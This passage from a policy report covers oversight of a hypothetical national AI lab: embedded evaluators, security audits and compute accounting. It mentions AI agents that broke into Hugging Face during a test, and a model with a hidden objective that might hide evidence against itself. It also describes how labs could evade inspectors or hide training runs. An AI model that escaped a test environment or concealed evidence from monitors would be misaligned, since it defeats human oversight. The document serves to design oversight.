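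Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed. The reason for withholding it doesn't apply to a government official who is bound by confidentiality and isn't building a competing model. A government that relies on embedded evaluators should insist on the full report.

### Disputes over publication and money

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Amodei had promised the previous month that evaluators would publish key findings "without editorial control". By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on from those terms. Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all its discussions. It said that it let evaluators it already knew control their own conclusions,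 but kept a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

The negotiators also discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That ban would protect trade secrets, but it would also stop evaluators from comparing labs the way bank examiners compare banks.

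Embedded evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. In September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and it is paying for the work directly. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

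Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion and would survive losing Anthropic as a client. But the executives who run the joint business would not welcome a damning report from their colleagues at Faculty, and an outsider cannot know whether those executives put pressure on Faculty. Anthropic partly concedes this point. CNBC (2026) reports that the company would prefer funding from pooled or government sources in the long term.

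METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and had raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources over six months. But a lab can still influence an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it can decline to invite the evaluator back. METR and Redwood Research, its partner in the investigation, acknowledged worrying that they might deter developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. According to Reuters, this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. A contract that guaranteed access would have spared them the worry.

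### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's best source is often a lab employee, whom the lab can dismiss. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according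 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. The leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and repeated OpenAI's commitment to bring in outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside safety organisation.

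Outsiders cannot settle this from the published accounts, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. A lab must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets. But whatever the truth, other employees have learned that a colleague whose job was to talk to evaluators was dismissed over how he did it. Balesni said former colleagues feared that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

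The draft contract bars the lab from punishing anyone for answering an official, but employees at Fennmoor would need stronger protection. The lab should also have to notify the officials' head office before dismissing anyone who has spoken to the officials in the past year, and to put its reasons and evidence in writing. An outside arbitrator could then determine whether the dismissal was for a leak or in reprisal for talking to officials. The officials would keep their own record of what each employee gave them, which would protect employees from false charges and expose any who had been dishonest.

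### OpenAI's narrower pilot

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes what each will study. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

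Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. The pilot consists of six weeks of on-site work from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, but cannot publish results about internal-only models. It accepts no payment and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

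Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI chooses in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule guards against gossip, but Apollo presumably has to tell OpenAI what it heard to get the confirmation, and that may identify the speaker.

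Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not leave such decisions to OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the valuable work of credible assessors, which nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

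Both reactions seem right. A pilot like Transluce's could find serious flaws in OpenAI's tests, but it would be very unlikely to find an undeclared training run, because the people with a reason to hide one would also decide which records and employees the assessors could see.

### Officials or outside evaluators

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to secure permanent places for outside evaluators inside AI labs. The evaluators would read the internal chat, sit in the cafeteria, look through logs and ask to speak to executives. His proposal covers leading labs in general, not government contractors specifically. He gives four reasons for using outsiders rather than officials.

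The first is skill. Leicht thinks the government lacks the people, while organisations like METR work at the forefront of their field and can hire quickly. That is largely true in the United States today, but outside organisations are short of people too. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six of them are already at Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has recruited researchers from leading labs, so a government can attract skilled people. Much of the work at Fennmoor would be checking chip-hours against job records and doors against access lists, which auditors and security engineers can do without having trained a frontier model.

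His second reason is that several departments want to control AI policy, and if one builds an inspection team but another wins control, the team may go to waste. Evaluators could serve whichever department wins. This is a good point about Washington, but it has less force for a national project, where the contract already names the department in charge.

Leicht also argues that lab staff trust evaluators more than they would trust government officials. He writes that if officials joined the safety team at lunch, the team would leave. Some of this distrust would fade, as it has at power stations, where workers are used to the inspectors. Employees also have better legal protection when they speak to an official. Employees of US federal contractors have a statutory defence against reprisal if they report serious mismanagement, law-breaking or danger to the public to a federal official overseeing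 the contract, but that statute does not protect them if they report the same thing to METR. It is also a crime to knowingly lie to a federal official about a material fact within the official's remit, even when not under oath.

Leicht's best argument against placing officials inside labs is that it is intrusive. He compares having officials in a company's daily life with the Chinese Communist Party's practice of placing its own people in industry, and wants evaluators to stand between the government's chain of command and the labs. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows why a lab might want this too. But his evaluators would not be very separate from the government, because they would act on its requests, and the ultimate sanction he describes is a call from the White House. A published contract that limits what officials may do with what they learn would protect a lab better than an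 evaluator who takes informal instructions.

Secrecy is another argument against using outside evaluators. A national project would probably hold classified material, and evaluators would need clearances that take months to obtain. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes preapproved devices, a list of permitted software and limits on which transcripts each researcher can read. Even with its precautions, METR has disclosed two security incidents from 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Governments also lose secrets, on a much larger scale, so the case for officials rests more on their clearances and legal powers than on better computer security.

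Officials and outside evaluators each have advantages in accountability. A minister can dismiss an official, and a legislature can question one. METR answers to its own board, but it publishes its findings, while bank supervisors keep their ratings secret. Leicht accepts that evaluators can be captured and that the government would have to oversee them, which requires some expertise within government anyway.

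At Fennmoor, officials and embedded evaluators could divide the work. Officials would hold the rights of access and check the facts about chips, weights, staff permissions and incidents. Evaluators with clearances would study the models, which takes skills that few people have. They could also examine Fennmoor's commercial jobs on the 150,000 chips that the government does not pay for, and tell officials only about jobs that don't match their description. Fennmoor's lawyers would find that easier to accept than officials reading its product plans. The government should choose and pay the evaluators, and give them a fixed term that nobody can cut short because of an unfavorable report.

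### The post at Fennmoor

Twelve resident officials would make a workable team: a leader, three engineers who have trained large models, two people who know data centres and computing records, two who know security, two experienced investigators, a contract lawyer, and a programmer who builds the team's own tools for reading logs. The evaluators could join them for a deep examination, as could specialists from elsewhere in government.

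At 40 hours each, the team has 480 hours a week. An ordinary week might look like this, with invented figures.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Compare job records, access logs and security alerts with the lab's reports | 110 |
| Follow up anything that does not match | 90 |
| Examine one subject in depth, such as who can copy the weights | 70 |
| Interview 20 employees in private | 60 |
| Walk through sites and watch engineers run queries on live systems | 60 |
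| Attend meetings | 50 |
| Write reports and hand over to colleagues | 40 |

The most useful meetings for officials to attend are the ones where managers divide up chips, approve large training runs, review security incidents and decide who may use a new model inside the lab. Officials should listen and ask questions but not vote, because an official who had voted to start a run would be reluctant to report later that it should not have started.

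For the private interviews, officials would choose half the people at random and the other half for what they are likely to know. Managers would not see either list in advance, and could not ask afterwards what anyone said. The random interviews are mainly useful as cover. When ten people a week are interviewed at random, an eleventh who has something to report attracts no attention. Random interviews are unlikely to uncover a secret by themselves. If eight of Fennmoor's 4,000 employees know about a hidden run that lasts six weeks, 60 random interviews have about an 11 per cent chance of reaching even one of them, who might then say nothing. Officials should also interview everyone who leaves the lab, since departing employees are often franker.

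The team should report to an inspection office outside the department that runs the project, just as DCMA's inspectors work outside the offices that buy weapons. The inspection office would control the team members' pay, promotion and next posting. The programme office would receive each report at the same time as the inspection office, and could attach a reply but not edit the report.

Urgent warnings need a faster route. Any member of the team could call a duty officer at any hour without the leader's permission, but only to report one of these events: weights leaving the lab, a model acting outside its limits, a large undeclared run, or a refusal to let officials in. The duty officer would have to tell the responsible minister within four hours. Meanwhile, the official who called could order Fennmoor to preserve the relevant logs, but only the contracting officer could suspend its use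 of chips. An outside reviewer should later examine every call. If most are trivial, ministers will start to ignore them, as the guards at Y-12 grew used to false alarms.

| Workforce and overseers | Employees per overseer |
|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons contractors, 2024: 1,800 federal staff | 31 |
| Fennmoor with a team of the average New York bank size: 21 | 190 |
| Fennmoor with the proposed team: 12 | 333 |
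| A nuclear power station with 700 workers: 2 resident inspectors | 350 |
| Fennmoor with a team the size of METR's at Anthropic: 6 | 667 |
| JPMorgan in 2012: about 65 OCC examiners | 4,000 |

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs dismissed METR's team in comments published by Global Security Mag, saying "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right that six people could not cover the whole lab, but small teams can do well with a narrow task. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. Krell also noted that large banks get teams of resident examiners. Six evaluators at a company of 4,000 would be far more per employee than JPMorgan's examiners were, but that ratio is a poor guide to oversight at an AI lab, because a few engineers can start a run on thousands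 of chips.

### How a lab can evade its residents

The simplest way for a lab to mislead residents is to choose what they see. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, the nonpublic evidence it used was existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees, according to METR. A lab could lie by omission in all of these. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI may just have been slow or disorganised. The investigators noticed the gaps because they had looked for what was missing. Residents should do the same with every set of records, for instance by checking for gaps in dates and job numbers before reading the contents.

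A lab can also make its decisions out of the official's sight. Suppose Fennmoor's managers settle everything by telephone the night before the weekly meeting on training runs. An official at the meeting will hear a short, agreeable discussion and learn nothing. Attending more meetings won't help, but the official might learn more by working backwards from the chips, picking a large job that is already running and asking who approved it, when, and on what evidence. If the approvals keep tracing back to unrecorded conversations, the team can report that. The contract can help by requiring the approval for any large run, with reasons, to be on file before the run starts.

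It is harder to notice when evaluators depend on the lab they are inspecting. An evaluator who works on a lab's laptop should assume that the lab can see which files they open, and a minder at the next desk would see this too. Either way, managers would learn what the team is investigating in time to change what it finds. The officials at Fennmoor would have to read the most sensitive files on the lab's machines, but they could keep their notes on government equipment and open enough irrelevant files to hide what they were looking for.

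A lab that shows resident officials everything can give them more than they can read. If each of Fennmoor's employees sends 50 internal messages a day, the officials would have 200,000 new messages to read daily. At ten seconds each, one day's messages would take about 556 hours, more than the whole team works in a week. Officials could instead read all messages in the channels used by the few dozen people who approve runs and control the weights, and search the rest when they have a question.

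AI can read faster than people, but it is not yet a reliable substitute for them. According to Mother Jones, METR and Redwood had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered much worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that the agents' output often left out key details, or was wrong or overconfident. If officials searched Fennmoor's logs with its own model, they would face a further risk, because a model with a hidden objective could leave out the evidence against itself. They should use a model from another developer, and have a person read some of the files in which it found nothing.

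## Auditing the lab's security

A security audit is meant to find out whether the lab's defences as a whole would stop a skilled thief. Resident officials are less likely to discover this, though they will notice if engineers share passwords or prop open a door.

### What the audit has to cover

Auditors should first establish who can copy the model weights. Suppose that at Fennmoor this list includes 300 engineers, the staff who manage backups, the software accounts that move files between machines, and perhaps employees of a cloud company that rents chips to the lab. The 32 specialists RAND (2024) interviewed about protecting weights disagreed about how many people should have access. Some said that weights could never be secure unless the lab cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND instead proposes letting engineers use a model through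 software that makes copying it difficult. Auditors can then focus on the smaller number of people who can bypass that software.

The people on that list are also the most serious insider risk. An employee may steal for money, out of a grievance or under threat. Auditors can check how the lab vets its staff, whether sensitive actions need two people, and whether anyone reads the access logs.

The audit should cover every building from which someone can access the weights, including offices as well as data centres. It should also cover the suppliers the lab depends on to make its chips, write its software and service its cooling systems.

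AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, need the same scrutiny as employees. They hold accounts and permissions, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been running inside a test. For each group of agents, auditors should find out which systems it can access, whether it can reach the internet, and who can stop it. Published standards offer little help so far. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts misbehaving models as an insider threat, but its first draft contains no safeguards designed specifically for such models.

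An audit of the weights will miss the know-how that makes models better, which is also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this know-how, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation. Auditors can't count the people who remember an idea the way they can count copies of a file.

### RAND's five levels

In its 2024 report, RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level to match each group.

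| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified | Ordinary commercial security products; a log of access |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified | Weights only on servers; control over the number of copies; outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | Software that makes copying difficult; an insider-threat programme; a first-rate outside team to attack the system |
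| 4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | 4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; regular attempts by the lab to extract its own weights |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

Some of these measures are easy to verify. For example, an auditor can directly measure a hardware limit on how fast data leaves the hall. If Fennmoor's weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second, sending out a full copy would take about 23 days, which gives the lab time to notice. But RAND's specialists argued heatedly about whether such limits work and whether a lab could operate under them.

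They largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Some believed that the Level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A lab that claims Level 4 is therefore reporting which measures it has installed, and nobody has shown that those measures would stop the attackers RAND lists for that level.

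Public statements about which security level labs have reached are vague. In *Security* (2025), a talk given that May, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3, with some far behind. This was her own guess, and she noted that labs did not publish the information. She was well placed to guess because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which brings together security staff from labs, government and data-centre companies.

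In the same month Anthropic announced that it had put its own third level of security, ASL-3, into effect for Claude Opus 4. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 differs from RAND's Level 3, which is partly about insiders. Anthropic excluded the most sophisticated insiders from the threats it claimed to withstand. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale, recommending levels from 2 to 4 for future models according to what they can do, but it did not include the level the company had reached.

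Level 5 is still only a plan, and RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach it. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to Level 5 within six months of deciding to. Their draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a rapid national effort towards the same goal.

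### An audit in order

Suppose the government wants Fennmoor to meet Level 3 now and Level 4 in two years. The auditors first turn Level 3 into requirements that the lab could fail. "Nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval" is a good requirement because an auditor can ask an engineer to try. "The lab restricts access to the weights" is too vague. The American standard NIST SP 800-171, which RAND includes in Level 3, has 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. The auditors would have to add requirements for weights and AI agents. They should settle the list before the work starts and not let Fennmoor choose it, since a lab would naturally choose what it already does. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria.

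Next the auditors list everything the lab must protect. RAND warns that a single spare copy of the weights, kept somewhere less secure, can defeat otherwise thorough defences. The auditors therefore need a way to check Fennmoor's own list. If the lab declares 40 copies of its 2-terabyte model, they should take up 80 terabytes. If its storage systems hold 110 terabytes of such files, someone has to explain the extra 30 terabytes, which could hold 15 more copies.

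The auditors first read the lab's policies, which takes a few days and mostly turns up gaps, such as a rule that nobody has updated since the lab opened a new site. Then they test whether people follow the rules. They should check every entry on a short list, for example by comparing the 300 engineers who can read the weights with the current payroll. If nine of them left the company last year, the lab is failing to remove access when people leave. For long lists, the auditors should choose the sample themselves. They might trip 100 of Fennmoor's 2,000 monitoring devices and follow each alarm until a guard responds.

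Audits should also cover the previous several months, since a lab can improve its security just for a visit. Under a scheme called SOC 2, accountants issue two kinds of report on a company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period. METR's Type I certification is reasonable for a small nonprofit, but a contractor lab should need Type II.

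The next step is an authorised attack exercise, in which outside specialists try to defeat the defences with the government's written permission. For Level 3, RAND calls for a first-rate, well-funded team with access to the lab's designs and code, and permission to test what an insider could do. The target should be a harmless file of the same size as the weights, so that the lab loses nothing if the team succeeds. The written permission should list the systems the team must leave alone and name someone who can stop the exercise at any hour. The auditors record whether the team reached the file, whether it got the file out, and how long Fennmoor took to notice.

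The audit report identifies the lab's weakest points, so auditors need strict security of their own. METR sets a useful example by giving each unreleased AI model an animal code name and logging its own security mistakes.

For every fault, the auditors agree on a deadline and the evidence that will prove the repair, and Fennmoor names a person responsible. The auditors should also ask what caused the fault. Removing the permissions of the nine people who have left is quick, but the problem will recur unless the personnel office tells the security team when someone leaves.

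Finally, the auditors test again. They should vary the test, because a lab that knows which 100 devices failed may repair only those. They should also retest some controls that passed. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Fennmoor's certificate might lapse if the lab moved the weights to a new data centre or gave its agents access to a new system.

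### What a facility clearance adds

A facility clearance is a government decision that a company may have access to classified information. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of them. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which cannot apply on its own. DCSA checks for foreign ownership or influence, and the company's most senior managers must hold personal clearances. The company must then appoint a security officer, run an insider-threat programme and accept government reviews.

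The investigation into ownership and people is the most valuable part because government investigators can consult records that a private employer never sees. Thiergart and colleagues describe a five-tier vetting system for labs as the strongest the private sector could feasibly run, but they leave open whether it would be enough against a determined state.

But the clearance rules protect classified information, and the weights of a commercial model are normally unclassified. Fennmoor could hold a clearance and keep its weights on a badly guarded server without breaking those rules. A cleared company needs further government approvals even to store classified documents on its premises or process them on its computers.

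It also fits AI labs poorly. Thiergart considers American clearance procedures too slow for the industry, and points out that labs employ many technical staff who are not US citizens, who can rarely get a clearance. The SL5 draft therefore replaces government clearances with the company's own vetting, and lets the company's chief security officer or a site security manager approve secure buildings. That would be faster, but Fennmoor would then be certifying its own premises. A government paying for the project should keep the final approval for itself.

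### When contractors score themselves

The Pentagon has already tried letting defence contractors assess their own security. A contractor that handled sensitive unclassified information had to compare itself with the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 and send the Pentagon a score. It started from a perfect score of 110 and subtracted one, three or five points for each requirement it did not meet, depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score was −203.

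MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, scored its own cybersecurity at 104 in January 2021. The next year, a consultant it had hired scored it at −142. Only about 22 per cent of the security requirements were in place, according to Skadden's *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (2025). The company had not passed its security obligations on to the firm that hosted its email. It also had no written plan for securing its systems, and an auditor would have discovered that quickly.

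MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the Justice Department subpoenaed it, according to JD Supra. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, which its own head of security had brought under the False Claims Act. The Act lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly bill it falsely, and it allows private citizens to bring such cases and share the proceeds.

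LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself the maximum cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors visited more than two years later, in 2024, and scored it at −170. In June 2026, the company agreed to a $507,144 False Claims Act settlement, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Foley's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that no whistleblower was involved, so the false score might have stood indefinitely if the assessors had gone elsewhere.

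These cases can't show how many contractors exaggerate, because the Justice Department pursues only those it hears about. Not every settlement is an admission, either. MORSECORP admitted the central facts, but Honeywell paid $2 million in 2026 to settle a cybersecurity case without any finding of liability, as Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* stresses. Some companies may also have misread the requirements, but an honest misreading would hardly explain a gap of 246 or 280 points on a 313-point scale.

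The Pentagon began adding Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requirements to new contracts in November 2025. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Many others will need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor every three years, and government assessors will examine those with the most sensitive work. A contractor that narrowly fails can receive a conditional certificate if it scores at least 88 and has no critical gaps, but it must fix the remaining gaps within 180 days.

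The contractor chooses and pays its outside assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. At Fennmoor the government should choose and pay the auditors, as with the embedded evaluators. It should also set much shorter deadlines for fixing the worst faults, since 180 days is far too long to leave an unexplained copy of the weights in place. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to build on schemes such as CMMC when developing security requirements for the AI it buys, so some labs may face this system anyway.

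### The compromised tests at Y-12

Outside assessors do not help much if the lab knows what they will test. The Y-12 uranium complex had this problem long before its 2012 break-in.

In June 2003 Y-12 staged four mock attacks to test its guards. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but they won all four. The federal site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two participating guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions. The inspector general concluded that the results were "tainted" and that nobody should rely on them.

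Investigators then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been leaking test details since the mid-1980s, including which building and even which wall the mock attackers would choose. They also said managers replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones and kept extra armed guards on standby. The investigators found no documents to confirm any of this, and two employees named by witnesses denied it, but the inspector general found the accounts credible. The arrangements also made leaks easy, because Wackenhut, the guard contractor, helped plan the tests its own guards took.

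A security test was compromised again nine years later. A month after the 2012 break-in, federal inspectors arrived to test the guards' knowledge, and one of them found a copy of the next day's written test in the patrol car of the guard-force official escorting him. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) established that many officers had received the test with its answers.

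The inspectors had emailed the test to the site's operating contractor to check it for accuracy. An official there forwarded it to the guard company, where an officer sent it to the shift captains as a study aid. His email warned that it "would not be a good idea for these to be left lying around". Everyone denied intending to cheat. The inspector general doubted them but had no direct proof that they were lying.

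The inspectors had involved the contractor because federal officials at such sites often knew too little about guard work to check the test questions. The federal security official at Y-12 had also received the test, but did not think it was his job to comment on it. NNSA blamed the contractor official who had passed the test on, but a government with its own experts would not have needed his opinion.

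At Fennmoor, the government's own security specialists should check the test plan. One or two lab employees may still need to know about an attack exercise, so that nobody calls the police or shuts down a data centre. They should not help defend the systems under test, and should sign a statement listing everyone they have told. After the 2012 leak, the inspectors began using emails that recipients could not forward, and in at least one case they checked the questions in person.

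The 2003 test also shows why it is useful to write down a prediction. The guards' victory prompted an investigation only because it contradicted the simulations. Before an exercise at Fennmoor, the attack team should record which defences it expects to fail, and the government should investigate a result that is much better than expected. A new test with a different plan would then show whether the lab had really improved. Auditors can also prevent substitutions by copying a method that Wackenhut adopted after managers learned about the standby guards. The organisers noted where every guard was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions. Fennmoor's exercise should likewise begin with whoever is on shift.

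### Passing an audit and being secure

A site can pass an honest audit and still be insecure. Y-12 received a favourable inspection two months before the break-in. An audit checks only the requirements on its list, so thieves can look for weaknesses that the list omits.

Real attackers may also have far more time than the testers. Eight testers working for six weeks do 48 person-weeks of work. Thiergart and colleagues define the attacker that Level 5 should stop as roughly 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. In a single year, that attacker would do more than 1,000 times as much work as the testers. If the testers fail to reach the file, the government has some evidence that the lab can stop criminals, but very little that it can stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

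The defence cases suggest that audits can uncover real neglect. The consultant found MORSECORP's neglect even though there was no sign that the company had lost protected information, so the government could not have learned of it by waiting for a theft. Weaker attackers also depend on neglect. RAND recounts that a breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw that had had a fix available for more than two years. However, the outdated software was on an employee's personal computer, so an audit limited to company machines would have missed it.

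A minister who reads in the audit's conclusion that Fennmoor "passed" will probably think the weights are safe. The auditors should instead write that on 1 March the lab met 112 of 120 requirements, that eight testers failed to remove the file in six weeks, and that nobody has tested the lab against an attacker with a state's resources.

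## Checking training records and computing power

A lab can guard its weights well and still train a model it has not declared, or train a declared model on data other than what it reports. To detect this, officials have to compare the lab's records with each other, with records that outsiders hold, and with what the chips were physically doing.

### The records of a training run

The lab writes most of the records of a training run and could alter them without outside help. Outsiders mainly hold records of the lab's payments and electricity use.

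| Record | What it shows | Could the lab alter it alone? | Who else has a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Which chips ran which program, and when | Yes | A cloud company, for rented chips |
| Data lists | What the model trained on, and where it came from | Yes | Suppliers, for the data they sold |
| Code versions | The training program and its settings | Yes, if it stores its own code | Usually nobody |
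| Saved model versions | The weights at intervals during the run | Yes, but a convincing fake series is hard to make | Usually nobody |
| Approvals | Who agreed to the run, and why | Yes | Sometimes the people who signed |
| Power readings | How hard the chips were working | Yes, on its own meters | The electricity supplier, for the whole site |
| Bills | Chips bought or rented, and power used | Yes, in its own accounts | Chip sellers, cloud companies and banks |

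The outsiders' records are hard to falsify but not very detailed. Suppose each of Fennmoor's 200,000 chips draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, so the site uses 200 megawatts. If 4,000 chips that should be idle were secretly busy, they would add less than 4 megawatts. A warm fortnight could change the power used for cooling by as much. The electricity supplier's monthly total can therefore show whether Fennmoor has roughly as many working chips as it claims, but not what a few thousand of them are doing.

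Officials can make it harder for the lab to change its records undetected by collecting digests, short strings computed from files that reveal any later alteration. If Fennmoor sends them a digest of its records every evening and then rewrites Tuesday's log on Friday, the log will no longer match Tuesday's digest. A digest can't show whether the log was accurate when it was first written.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists further precautions. A lab should keep its data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and require more than one person to approve any change. It should log every filter it applies to the data and note which model generated each piece of artificial data. It should also record who approved a model for use, after what tests, and how they expected it to behave.

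Ideally the lab would also save the model after every training step, along with the data and random numbers used in that step, but Banerjee and Aarne concede this would probably take too much storage. If Fennmoor's 2-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 200,000 terabytes. Saving the weights only every thousandth step would take 200 terabytes. The contract should fix the interval before the run starts, so that Fennmoor can't later claim it never saved a version it wants to hide.

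### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means matching all the computing power a lab has against the uses it declares. The calculation is a simple balance:

*capacity − declared uses − idle time = unexplained remainder*

A lab could prove that it has not done something by accounting for all its computing power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that a developer could show it never trained a model above a certain size by producing receipts for all its jobs. The receipts would have to show that none of the jobs was part of such a training run and that together the jobs used the full capacity of its data centres.

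Fennmoor's records leave 4.32 million of its 144 million monthly chip-hours unaccounted for. If officials confirm that broken or idle machines explain a third of the gap, 2.88 million chip-hours remain unexplained.

| Fennmoor's month | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 144.00 |
| Declared uses | 139.68 |
| Confirmed idle or broken | 1.44 |
| Unexplained remainder | 2.88 |

The remainder is 2 per cent of capacity, or 4,000 chips running day and night. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, all 200,000 chips would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ useful operations, and the 4,000 would perform about 4 × 10²⁴. In five months, the hidden total would reach about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly the amount that outside researchers estimate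 OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

A lab using current methods would get a far better model than GPT-4 from the same number of training operations. It could also use those operations to modify a frontier model it already has, which takes much less computing power than training one from scratch.

A government can't use such accounts to enforce a limit smaller than the amount of computing they might miss. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2 per cent error would let Fennmoor reach that threshold undetected in about two and a half months, and the 10²⁶ threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives bill in two years. To be sure that Fennmoor could not hide 10²⁵ operations in a year, officials would have to account for all but 0.4 per cent of its capacity.

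A percentage limit also permits more hidden work as the lab grows. With a million chips, a 2 per cent error would hide a GPT-4-sized run every month. The contract should therefore limit the remainder to a fixed total of operations per year, and require more precise accounts as Fennmoor buys more chips.

One way to reduce the precision needed is to make some chips useless for large training runs. The chips in a large run normally have to exchange huge amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing chips into small groups with connections too slow for that exchange. Fennmoor could still use these groups to serve customers, and officials could concentrate on the other chips.

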